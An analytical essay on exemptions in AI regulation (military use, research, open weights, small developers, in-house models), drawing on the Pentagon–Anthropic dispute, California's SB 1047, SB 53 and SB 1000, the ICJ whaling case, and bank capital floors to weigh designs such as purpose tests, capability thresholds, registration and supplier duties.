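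In late February 2026 the US government told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified work almost immediately and said it contained similar limits.

Two courts have ruled differently on the Pentagon's designations of Anthropic as a supply chain risk. On 27 August a federal judge in California called one designation unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). Under that ruling, the Pentagon could choose another supplier but couldn't tell its contractors to avoid unrelated business with Anthropic (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation (Defense News, 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of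 Anthropic*), made under another law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. One judge dissented, and Anthropic was considering its next steps (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

The dispute matters here because Anthropic's contract terms were among the few limits on military use of its model that came from outside the government. Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggests the appeals ruling could make contractors more careful about publicising disputes. If suppliers also become more willing to drop their limits, military AI will have less oversight even though no company has moved and no exemption has changed.

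### Exempt from civilian law, but not from every rule

Military AI still has rules, but armed forces and the governments that command them do most of the enforcement.

| Rule | What it requires | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, revised in 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, and senior review of most autonomous weapons | The Pentagon |
| US framework for AI in national security, 2024 | No use of AI to remove humans from decisions to launch nuclear weapons, and risk checks for other sensitive uses | The agencies that use the AI |
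| Law of armed conflict | No attacks aimed at civilians, and no civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain | Mainly each country's own military and courts, occasionally an international court |
| European Defence Fund rules, 2021 | No EU money for lethal autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | The European Commission |

Directive 3000.09 allows autonomous weapons, but senior officials normally have to approve one before development begins and again before soldiers use it. The directive exempts some systems, such as supervised ones that defend a base against sudden attack, and the deputy defence secretary can waive the review when the need is urgent. The Pentagon can also rewrite the directive without asking Congress, just as a president can replace the national-security framework.

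The law of armed conflict is harder to change because it is based on treaties and long practice. Countries that have joined the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions must check whether a new weapon could be used lawfully. The United States hasn't joined it but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy. Reviewers wouldn't necessarily check whether a chatbot invents intelligence reports or whether its training data contains errors, unless those problems affected an attack.

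The European Defence Fund's ban, like the American rules on biological research, is a condition of funding. It does not cover a company that pays for such a weapon itself or sells it to a national government.

Enforcement depends a good deal on staff. In May 2025 the US defence secretary cut the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to about half its size. An army has a strong interest in weapons that work, so its own engineers will still test them. But those engineers may pay less attention to harm to other people, which is partly why civilian law puts a regulator outside the company.

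### Defence money and the civilian exemption

OpenAI, Meta and Google all loosened their limits on military work before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and no federal law imposed general safety duties on their civilian models. They therefore had almost no regulation to avoid by working for the Pentagon. This timing is evidence against the idea that the exemption for military systems drew AI companies into defence, since the move should then have started when civilian work became more heavily regulated.

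SB 53 contains a kind of military exemption, because its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful activity by the federal government. But a Pentagon contract doesn't exempt a developer from the law, since the developer must still assess the model if it also sells it to the public.

Europe is a fairer test, because the Commission's first draft of the AI Act, published in April 2021, exempted military systems. Investors in a defence company therefore knew from then on that the Act would probably not apply to it. The German company Helsing, which makes AI software and drones for armed forces, was founded that year and raised about €100 million in November. It then raised €209 million in 2023, €450 million in 2024 and €600 million in 2025.

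Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 explains this growth much better than the exemption. EU governments spent about €343 billion on defence in 2024, up from a little over €200 billion in 2021, according to the European Defence Agency. They also saw in the war how useful drones and targeting software could be. In June 2025 NATO members agreed to aim for 5% of GDP on defence and related security by 2035.

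American companies grew at the same time without a comparable exemption. Anduril raised $1.5 billion in 2024 and $2.5 billion in 2025. If the EU exemption had been the main cause, European defence companies should have grown faster than American ones after 2021. Two companies are far too few for a difference-in-differences study, and American investors had more money to begin with. Still, similar growth on both sides of the Atlantic points to a shared cause.

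The savings from the exemption are also small compared with the business available. The estimated €400,000 cost of complying with the EU AI Act is about 0.07% of what Helsing raised in 2025, so its founders are unlikely to have chosen the military market to avoid it.

The exemption could matter more to a small company that can sell the same product to civilians and soldiers. For example, a start-up with €5 million in revenue that makes camera software for airports and barracks might stop selling to airports and keep selling to barracks once the Act's duties for high-risk biometric systems begin in December 2027. To show migration, researchers would have to wait until at least 2028, find companies that did this, and compare them with similar ones in Britain or the United States, where defence demand also rose but the Act doesn't cover domestic sales.

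### From the battlefield to the police

Technology built for armies has reached the police, though the documented cases are older than the EU exemption. One of the clearest is aerial surveillance in Baltimore. An engineer who had helped the US Air Force develop a system for watching Iraqi cities from the air later founded a company that offered a similar service to police. Its planes photographed much of Baltimore in 2016 and again in 2020 so that analysts could trace people and vehicles back from crime scenes.

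The public didn't know about the 2016 flights over Baltimore. Private donors paid for them, so the police didn't need to ask the city for money. After the 2020 programme ended, a federal appeals court held that letting police use the recordings without a warrant was unconstitutional. The American military had no duty to consider how its system might affect people in Baltimore, and the court could act only after the planes had flown.

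Palantir followed a similar route into German policing. It developed its early software for American intelligence agencies, with money from the CIA's investment arm. Police in the state of Hesse began using a version in 2017 to search and connect records from different databases. In 2023 Germany's constitutional court found that the laws permitting this in Hesse and Hamburg allowed too much intrusion into privacy, and set limits on such analysis.

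In both cases the checks came from constitutional law after the police had adopted the technology, or at least obtained the power to use it. Neither case shows that developers chose military work to avoid civilian rules. Armies and intelligence agencies paid for the technology because they wanted it, and the companies later found new customers.

No well-documented case has yet emerged of a system built under the EU AI Act's military exemption and then passed to the police. That is weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because armies seldom disclose what they lend. The Act's duties for high-risk biometric systems also have yet to begin, and until they do, many police forces would gain little legally by acquiring a system from the military instead of buying a civilian one.

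Much AI now moves from commercial to military use. Claude, GPT and Llama were commercial models, already tested by their developers for public use, before the Pentagon used them. But a military customer may get a different version. Anthropic built models for national-security customers that refuse fewer requests involving classified material. If a police force later received a model like that, it could learn little about the model's safety from tests on the public version.

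## Why exemptions exist and how they can be narrowed

The EU couldn't simply delete the military exemption from the AI Act, even to help police forces learn more about systems they get from armies. The Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state and gives the EU only a limited role in defence. Covering military systems would probably take separate national laws or a new treaty. Most other exemptions are easier to remove, but legislators had reasons for those too, some of them good.

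### Why legislators leave work out

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects scientific research from constraint, and Yew and colleagues quote a recital under which the AI Act should respect the freedom of science. A practical argument for exemptions is that researchers often can't predict what an experiment will show, so they can't easily complete a risk assessment designed for finished products.

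Some exempt research also makes AI safer. Researchers have to build a model that behaves badly to learn whether training can remove hidden bad behaviour, and they have to write attacks to find holes in a model's safeguards. If every such experiment needed approval, security researchers would have to wait, while criminals would carry on without it.

In the United States, free-speech law limits how the government can regulate publication. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, such as requiring permission before someone publishes. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include free-speech protections anyway. The case for treating weights as speech seems weaker than the one Daniel Bernstein made for encryption code, because programmers can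 read source code and learn from it directly, while a model's weights are billions of numbers that mean little until a computer runs them.

The Supreme Court set out the usual protections in a 1965 film censorship case. A censor must decide within a short fixed period and go to court to justify a ban, and the court must rule quickly. The panel that sided with Bernstein objected that the encryption rules had no firm deadlines and no court review. A licensing office for model weights that followed the 1965 rules would have to assess a new model within weeks and, to block it, persuade a judge that it was dangerous, perhaps with classified evidence.

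Lawmakers usually exempt small developers because of compliance costs, but California recently removed such an exemption. Its AI Transparency Act requires providers of image, video and audio generators to embed a hidden mark in their output. Until 30 September 2026, the act covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. A new law, SB 1000, then removed that threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026).

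*SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a critique of the draft from August, points out that the change would cover anyone who adapts an image model and posts it publicly. The critique gives the penalty as $5,000 per violation, with each day counting separately, so a hobbyist who missed one requirement for a month could owe $150,000. A cautious hobbyist might stop publishing, even though prosecutors probably wouldn't make hobbyists a priority and the law lets small providers link to somebody else's tool for checking the marks instead of building one.

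Politics is often the deciding reason for an exemption, though it is the least principled one. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to assess them for catastrophic risks. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), Newsom objected that the bill set strict standards by model size without adequately considering whether systems were used in high-risk settings.

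SB 53 became law a year later in a much weaker form. It no longer required audits and applied mainly to the biggest companies, according to Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance*. San Francisco Public Press' *California’s new AI safety law created the illusion of whistleblower protections* reports that lawmakers also cut the fine for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million. *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) links the changes to industry lobbying.

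Newsom might have signed a stronger bill, so some of the concessions may have been unnecessary. A narrow law can also be a first step toward a broader one. In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws regulating who may audit AI companies, but they don't restore the audit requirement dropped from SB 53.

### What California changed for open-source developers

California's lawmakers have revised at least three bills after open-source developers objected. The first was SB 1047, which required developers to be able to shut down their models. The AI Alliance, a group that promotes open AI, objected that developers lose control of a model once others download it, as Campus Technology's *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024) reports.

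By June 2024 the shutdown duty covered only copies of a model that the developer controlled, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written on behalf of one of the bill's sponsors, describes two more changes that the bill's author made in August. Anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune an existing model would have no duties. The original developer would be responsible only for harm that its model had caused or materially enabled.

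SC Media's *Changes to controversial California AI safety bill fail to satisfy critics* reports that some critics still thought the bill would hurt open-source projects. The $10 million threshold also left the same gap as the EU's rule on modified models, since removing a model's safeguards costs far less than that.

An earlier version of SB 1000 required providers to revoke the licence of anyone who modified a system so that it no longer marked its output. GitHub, Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs objected that open-source licences are permanent. The Software Freedom Conservancy (2026), itself an open-source organisation, published a template letter to senators disputing this claim.

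The final text, as CalMatters (2026) reproduces it, lets a provider send a notice instead of ending the licence. The provider must do one or the other within 72 hours of learning of a violation by an identifiable licensee. After a notice, the licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it, and to report back. If the licensee does neither, the provider must tell the state's attorney general. Providers don't have to look for violations.

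The third bill, AB 1856, changed a law that requires operating systems to give apps a user's age range. Volunteers who maintain versions of Linux, a free operating system, often have no user accounts from which they could get an age. Lawmakers exempted anyone who distributes an operating system under a licence that lets people copy, redistribute and modify it. CyberInsider (2026) reports final votes of 39–0 and 69–0.

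Slater (2026) concludes from such cases in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that duties should depend on what a developer knows and controls, and that openness alone shouldn't exempt a project. SB 1000's notice procedure fits this principle better than AB 1856, which exempts distributors based only on their licence.

The principle supports more regulation of AI models than it might seem to. A developer can be asked to test a model before uploading it, even though it would be unfair to ask the developer to monitor thousands of strangers.

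### An objective test of research

The best-known attempt to police a research exemption is in whaling. The International Whaling Commission agreed to ban commercial whaling in 1982. Japan dropped its objection in 1986 and the following season began a research programme in the Antarctic that killed more than 6,700 minke whales over 18 years. In 2005 it started a second programme with a target of about 850 minke whales a year, roughly double the earlier target, plus 50 fin whales and 50 humpbacks.

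Australia sued in 2010. The whaling treaty exempts whales killed "for purposes of scientific research" under a government permit, and the judges had to decide what that meant. Under the International Court of Justice's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014), a country can't settle the matter just by calling its whaling research. The judges asked two questions:

1. Does the programme involve scientific research?
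2. Are its design and implementation reasonable for achieving its stated objectives?

This let the judges look at evidence such as the number of whales killed, how Japan chose that number and what the programme had published, without having to define science or guess at officials' motives. Japan could sell the meat, but it couldn't fund the research by killing more whales than the research needed. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied whether it could kill fewer whales by using other methods, such as taking small tissue samples from live animals.

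The Court accepted that the programme was broadly scientific but did not accept that its design was reasonable, according to ELAW's *Whaling in the Antarctic (Australia v. Japan)*. It ordered Japan to stop the programme. Payne (*Australia v. Japan*, 2014) notes that the decision did not affect Japan's North Pacific hunt and allowed future programmes that met the treaty's requirements.

The judgment had a real but limited effect. Japan returned to the Antarctic in 2015 with a new programme and a target of 333 minke whales, about 60% below the old one. Actual catches fell by less, because the whalers had been catching far fewer whales than the old target. In 2019 Japan left the Whaling Commission and resumed commercial whaling in its own waters. The test worked against relabelling, but it couldn't bind a country that was free to leave the treaty. A company can't avoid the EU AI Act as easily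 if it wants to sell in Europe.

European regulators could apply a similar test to the Act's exemption for models whose "sole purpose" is research. Suppose a company says its in-house model is a tool for studying deception, but 2,000 programmers use it every day to write code for the company's products. A regulator could conclude that research isn't the model's sole purpose without proving that anyone had lied, because studying deception doesn't require that many programmers to use the model for product work.

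However, the judges in the whaling case had records to examine, because the treaty required governments to report every permit and Japan had sent its research plan to the Commission's scientific committee. The AI Act doesn't require a developer to tell anyone that it is relying on the research exemption. The whaling case also took almost four years, and most AI models would be obsolete by then.

### Exemptions that end at a capability line

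An exemption can instead end once a model becomes capable enough to be dangerous. The EU stops applying its exemptions for open-source models at the systemic-risk threshold, and the White House reportedly planned something similar for its tests. OpenAI, which sells closed models, called in September 2026 for "mandatory, capability-based" national rules, Xinhua reports. This approach exempts most students and start-ups without requiring anyone to judge their motives.

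The EU's version is too new to have much of a record, but American chip controls show the risk of fixed thresholds, since Nvidia repeatedly designed chips to fall just below them. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, argues that companies would find it harder to time their releases around a threshold that moves. SB 1047 would have had officials update its compute threshold every year. A moving threshold also makes planning harder for honest developers, because a training run that is exempt when a company orders the chips may be covered by the time it finishes.

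A capability threshold for open-weight models also has to allow for later improvements, because better tools could make a published model dangerous six months after release. A cautious legislator might set a lower threshold for open models than for closed ones, or test open models with the best add-on tools available. Either choice would delay some harmless releases.

### Light duties for exempt developers

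A law can also excuse developers from most duties but still require them to register. Under the encryption reform of 2000, for example, programmers who published source code only had to notify officials. This took almost no effort, and programmers published freely. Officials dropped the requirement for most standard encryption in 2021, so they presumably weren't learning much from the notices by then.

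The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security standards for software and connected devices, takes a similar approach. Slater notes that it mostly excludes non-commercial open-source software but sets lighter rules for "stewards", such as foundations that support important projects. Stewards must have a security policy and cooperate with regulators, but regulators can't fine them. Most of the Act's duties begin in December 2027, so it is too early to know whether this works.

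An AI developer could file a one-page registration for an exempt model, listing the exemption it relies on, the training compute, the number of users and a person to contact. Regulators would then have the records they need to apply a purpose test, and researchers could count how many projects use each exemption. Penalties could discourage false claims. SB 1000, for example, exempts assistive technology for disabled people until 2029, and a provider that falsely claims this exemption faces a $50,000 penalty.

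Registration works best with people who have little to hide, unlike the operators of the Reedley laboratory.

### Duties on suppliers

Regulators can find suppliers of computing power more easily than they can find every customer. SB 1047 would have required anyone running a large computing cluster to identify customers who used enough computing power to train a covered model, ask what they planned to do with it and keep records for seven years. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut the training down. These rules would have applied to clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second. At that speed, a cluster would take about 12 days to perform 10^26 operations.

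The veto meant that nobody tested this idea, but banks have had to check their customers for decades. Their records have helped investigators trace criminal money, but banks have also closed the accounts of charities and money-transfer companies because that was cheaper than checking them properly.

Download sites might react the same way. From January 2027, California will forbid them to knowingly offer image, video or audio generators that don't mark their output. The August critique of SB 1000 predicts that sites will filter uploads or block Californians instead of assessing each model.

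Supplier duties also do little about the largest developers, because a company that trains models in its own data centre is its own supplier and would be checking itself.

### Minimum standards and expiry dates

Bank regulators faced a similar problem with self-assessment. Large banks may use their own models to estimate how risky their loans are, and a lower estimate means they need less capital. Some banks chose assumptions that made their loans look less risky. International rules agreed in 2017 therefore set a floor for these estimates at 72.5% of the figure a standard formula gives.

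For example, suppose the standard formula gives €100 billion of risk-weighted loans and the bank's own model gives €50 billion. Under the floor, the bank must use €72.5 billion. If it must hold capital equal to 10% of that, its requirement rises from €5 billion to €7.25 billion. The EU only began phasing in the floor in 2025, and Britain postponed its start to 2027, so there is little evidence yet of how well it works.

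Mehta applies the idea to models that AI companies use in-house, and proposes a risk score for each model. The score is the model's training compute multiplied by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how independently it can act and one for how many systems and people it can reach. Mehta sets a minimum for reach because a powerful model in a sealed environment would otherwise score almost zero, even though an engineer could connect it to the company's network the next day. If the true figure for reach is 0.01 and the minimum is 0.1, the score is ten times higher than it would be without the minimum, and the company has to do more testing.

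Mehta accepts that the comparison with banks has limits. An auditor can check a loan against the borrower's records, but nothing similar exists for a model's capabilities. A floor also has to be high enough, because a weak one made the product less safe in Laufer and colleagues' two-firm model.

Lawmakers can also make an exemption expire unless somebody renews it. American copyright law bans people from breaking digital locks, and for more than two decades officials have decided every three years which uses to exempt. Security researchers won an exemption in 2015 and have kept it since, but they had to argue for it from scratch until officials simplified renewals in 2018. In 2024 officials refused a new exemption for research into bias and other flaws in generative AI.

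AI changes a lot in three years, so a yearly review might suit it better. But frequent reviews favour companies that can afford to send lawyers to every one.

### Which design fits which exemption

| Exemption | Best-suited design | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Purpose test, supported by registration | Slow, and depends on good records |
| Open weights | Capability line, with testing before release | Officials can't correct a mistake afterwards |
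| Small developers | Registration, plus a capability line under yearly review | Less certainty for developers |
| In-house models | Minimum standards, checked by outsiders | The company holds most of the evidence |
| Rented computing power | Duties on cloud providers | Misses developers with their own chips |
| Military systems | Duties on civilian buyers | Doesn't cover military use |

The last of these could work within the EU's limited powers. A law could forbid police forces to use a former military system until they had its technical documents and test results. Armies that wanted to lend their systems would then have a reason to keep these records.

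Any duty that depends on changing a model after release is very hard to enforce when the weights are open. Users need only an afternoon to remove the code that marks a model's output, according to the critique of SB 1000. Testing before release is much easier to enforce, because the developer still has the only copy and usually wants to stay on good terms with the government.

The purpose test would probably be hardest to apply to secret work, because a regulator can't compare a project's design with its aims if it doesn't know the project exists. Large data centres are difficult to hide, and their suppliers know who buys the chips and electricity, but none of that reveals what a model can do. To find that out, regulators need inspectors, or employees who are willing to talk. San Francisco Public Press reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53's protection for such employees before the bill passed.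 In a classified military project, an employee who talks to a civilian regulator may be committing a crime, so any outside check would have to come from inspectors or legislators with security clearance.
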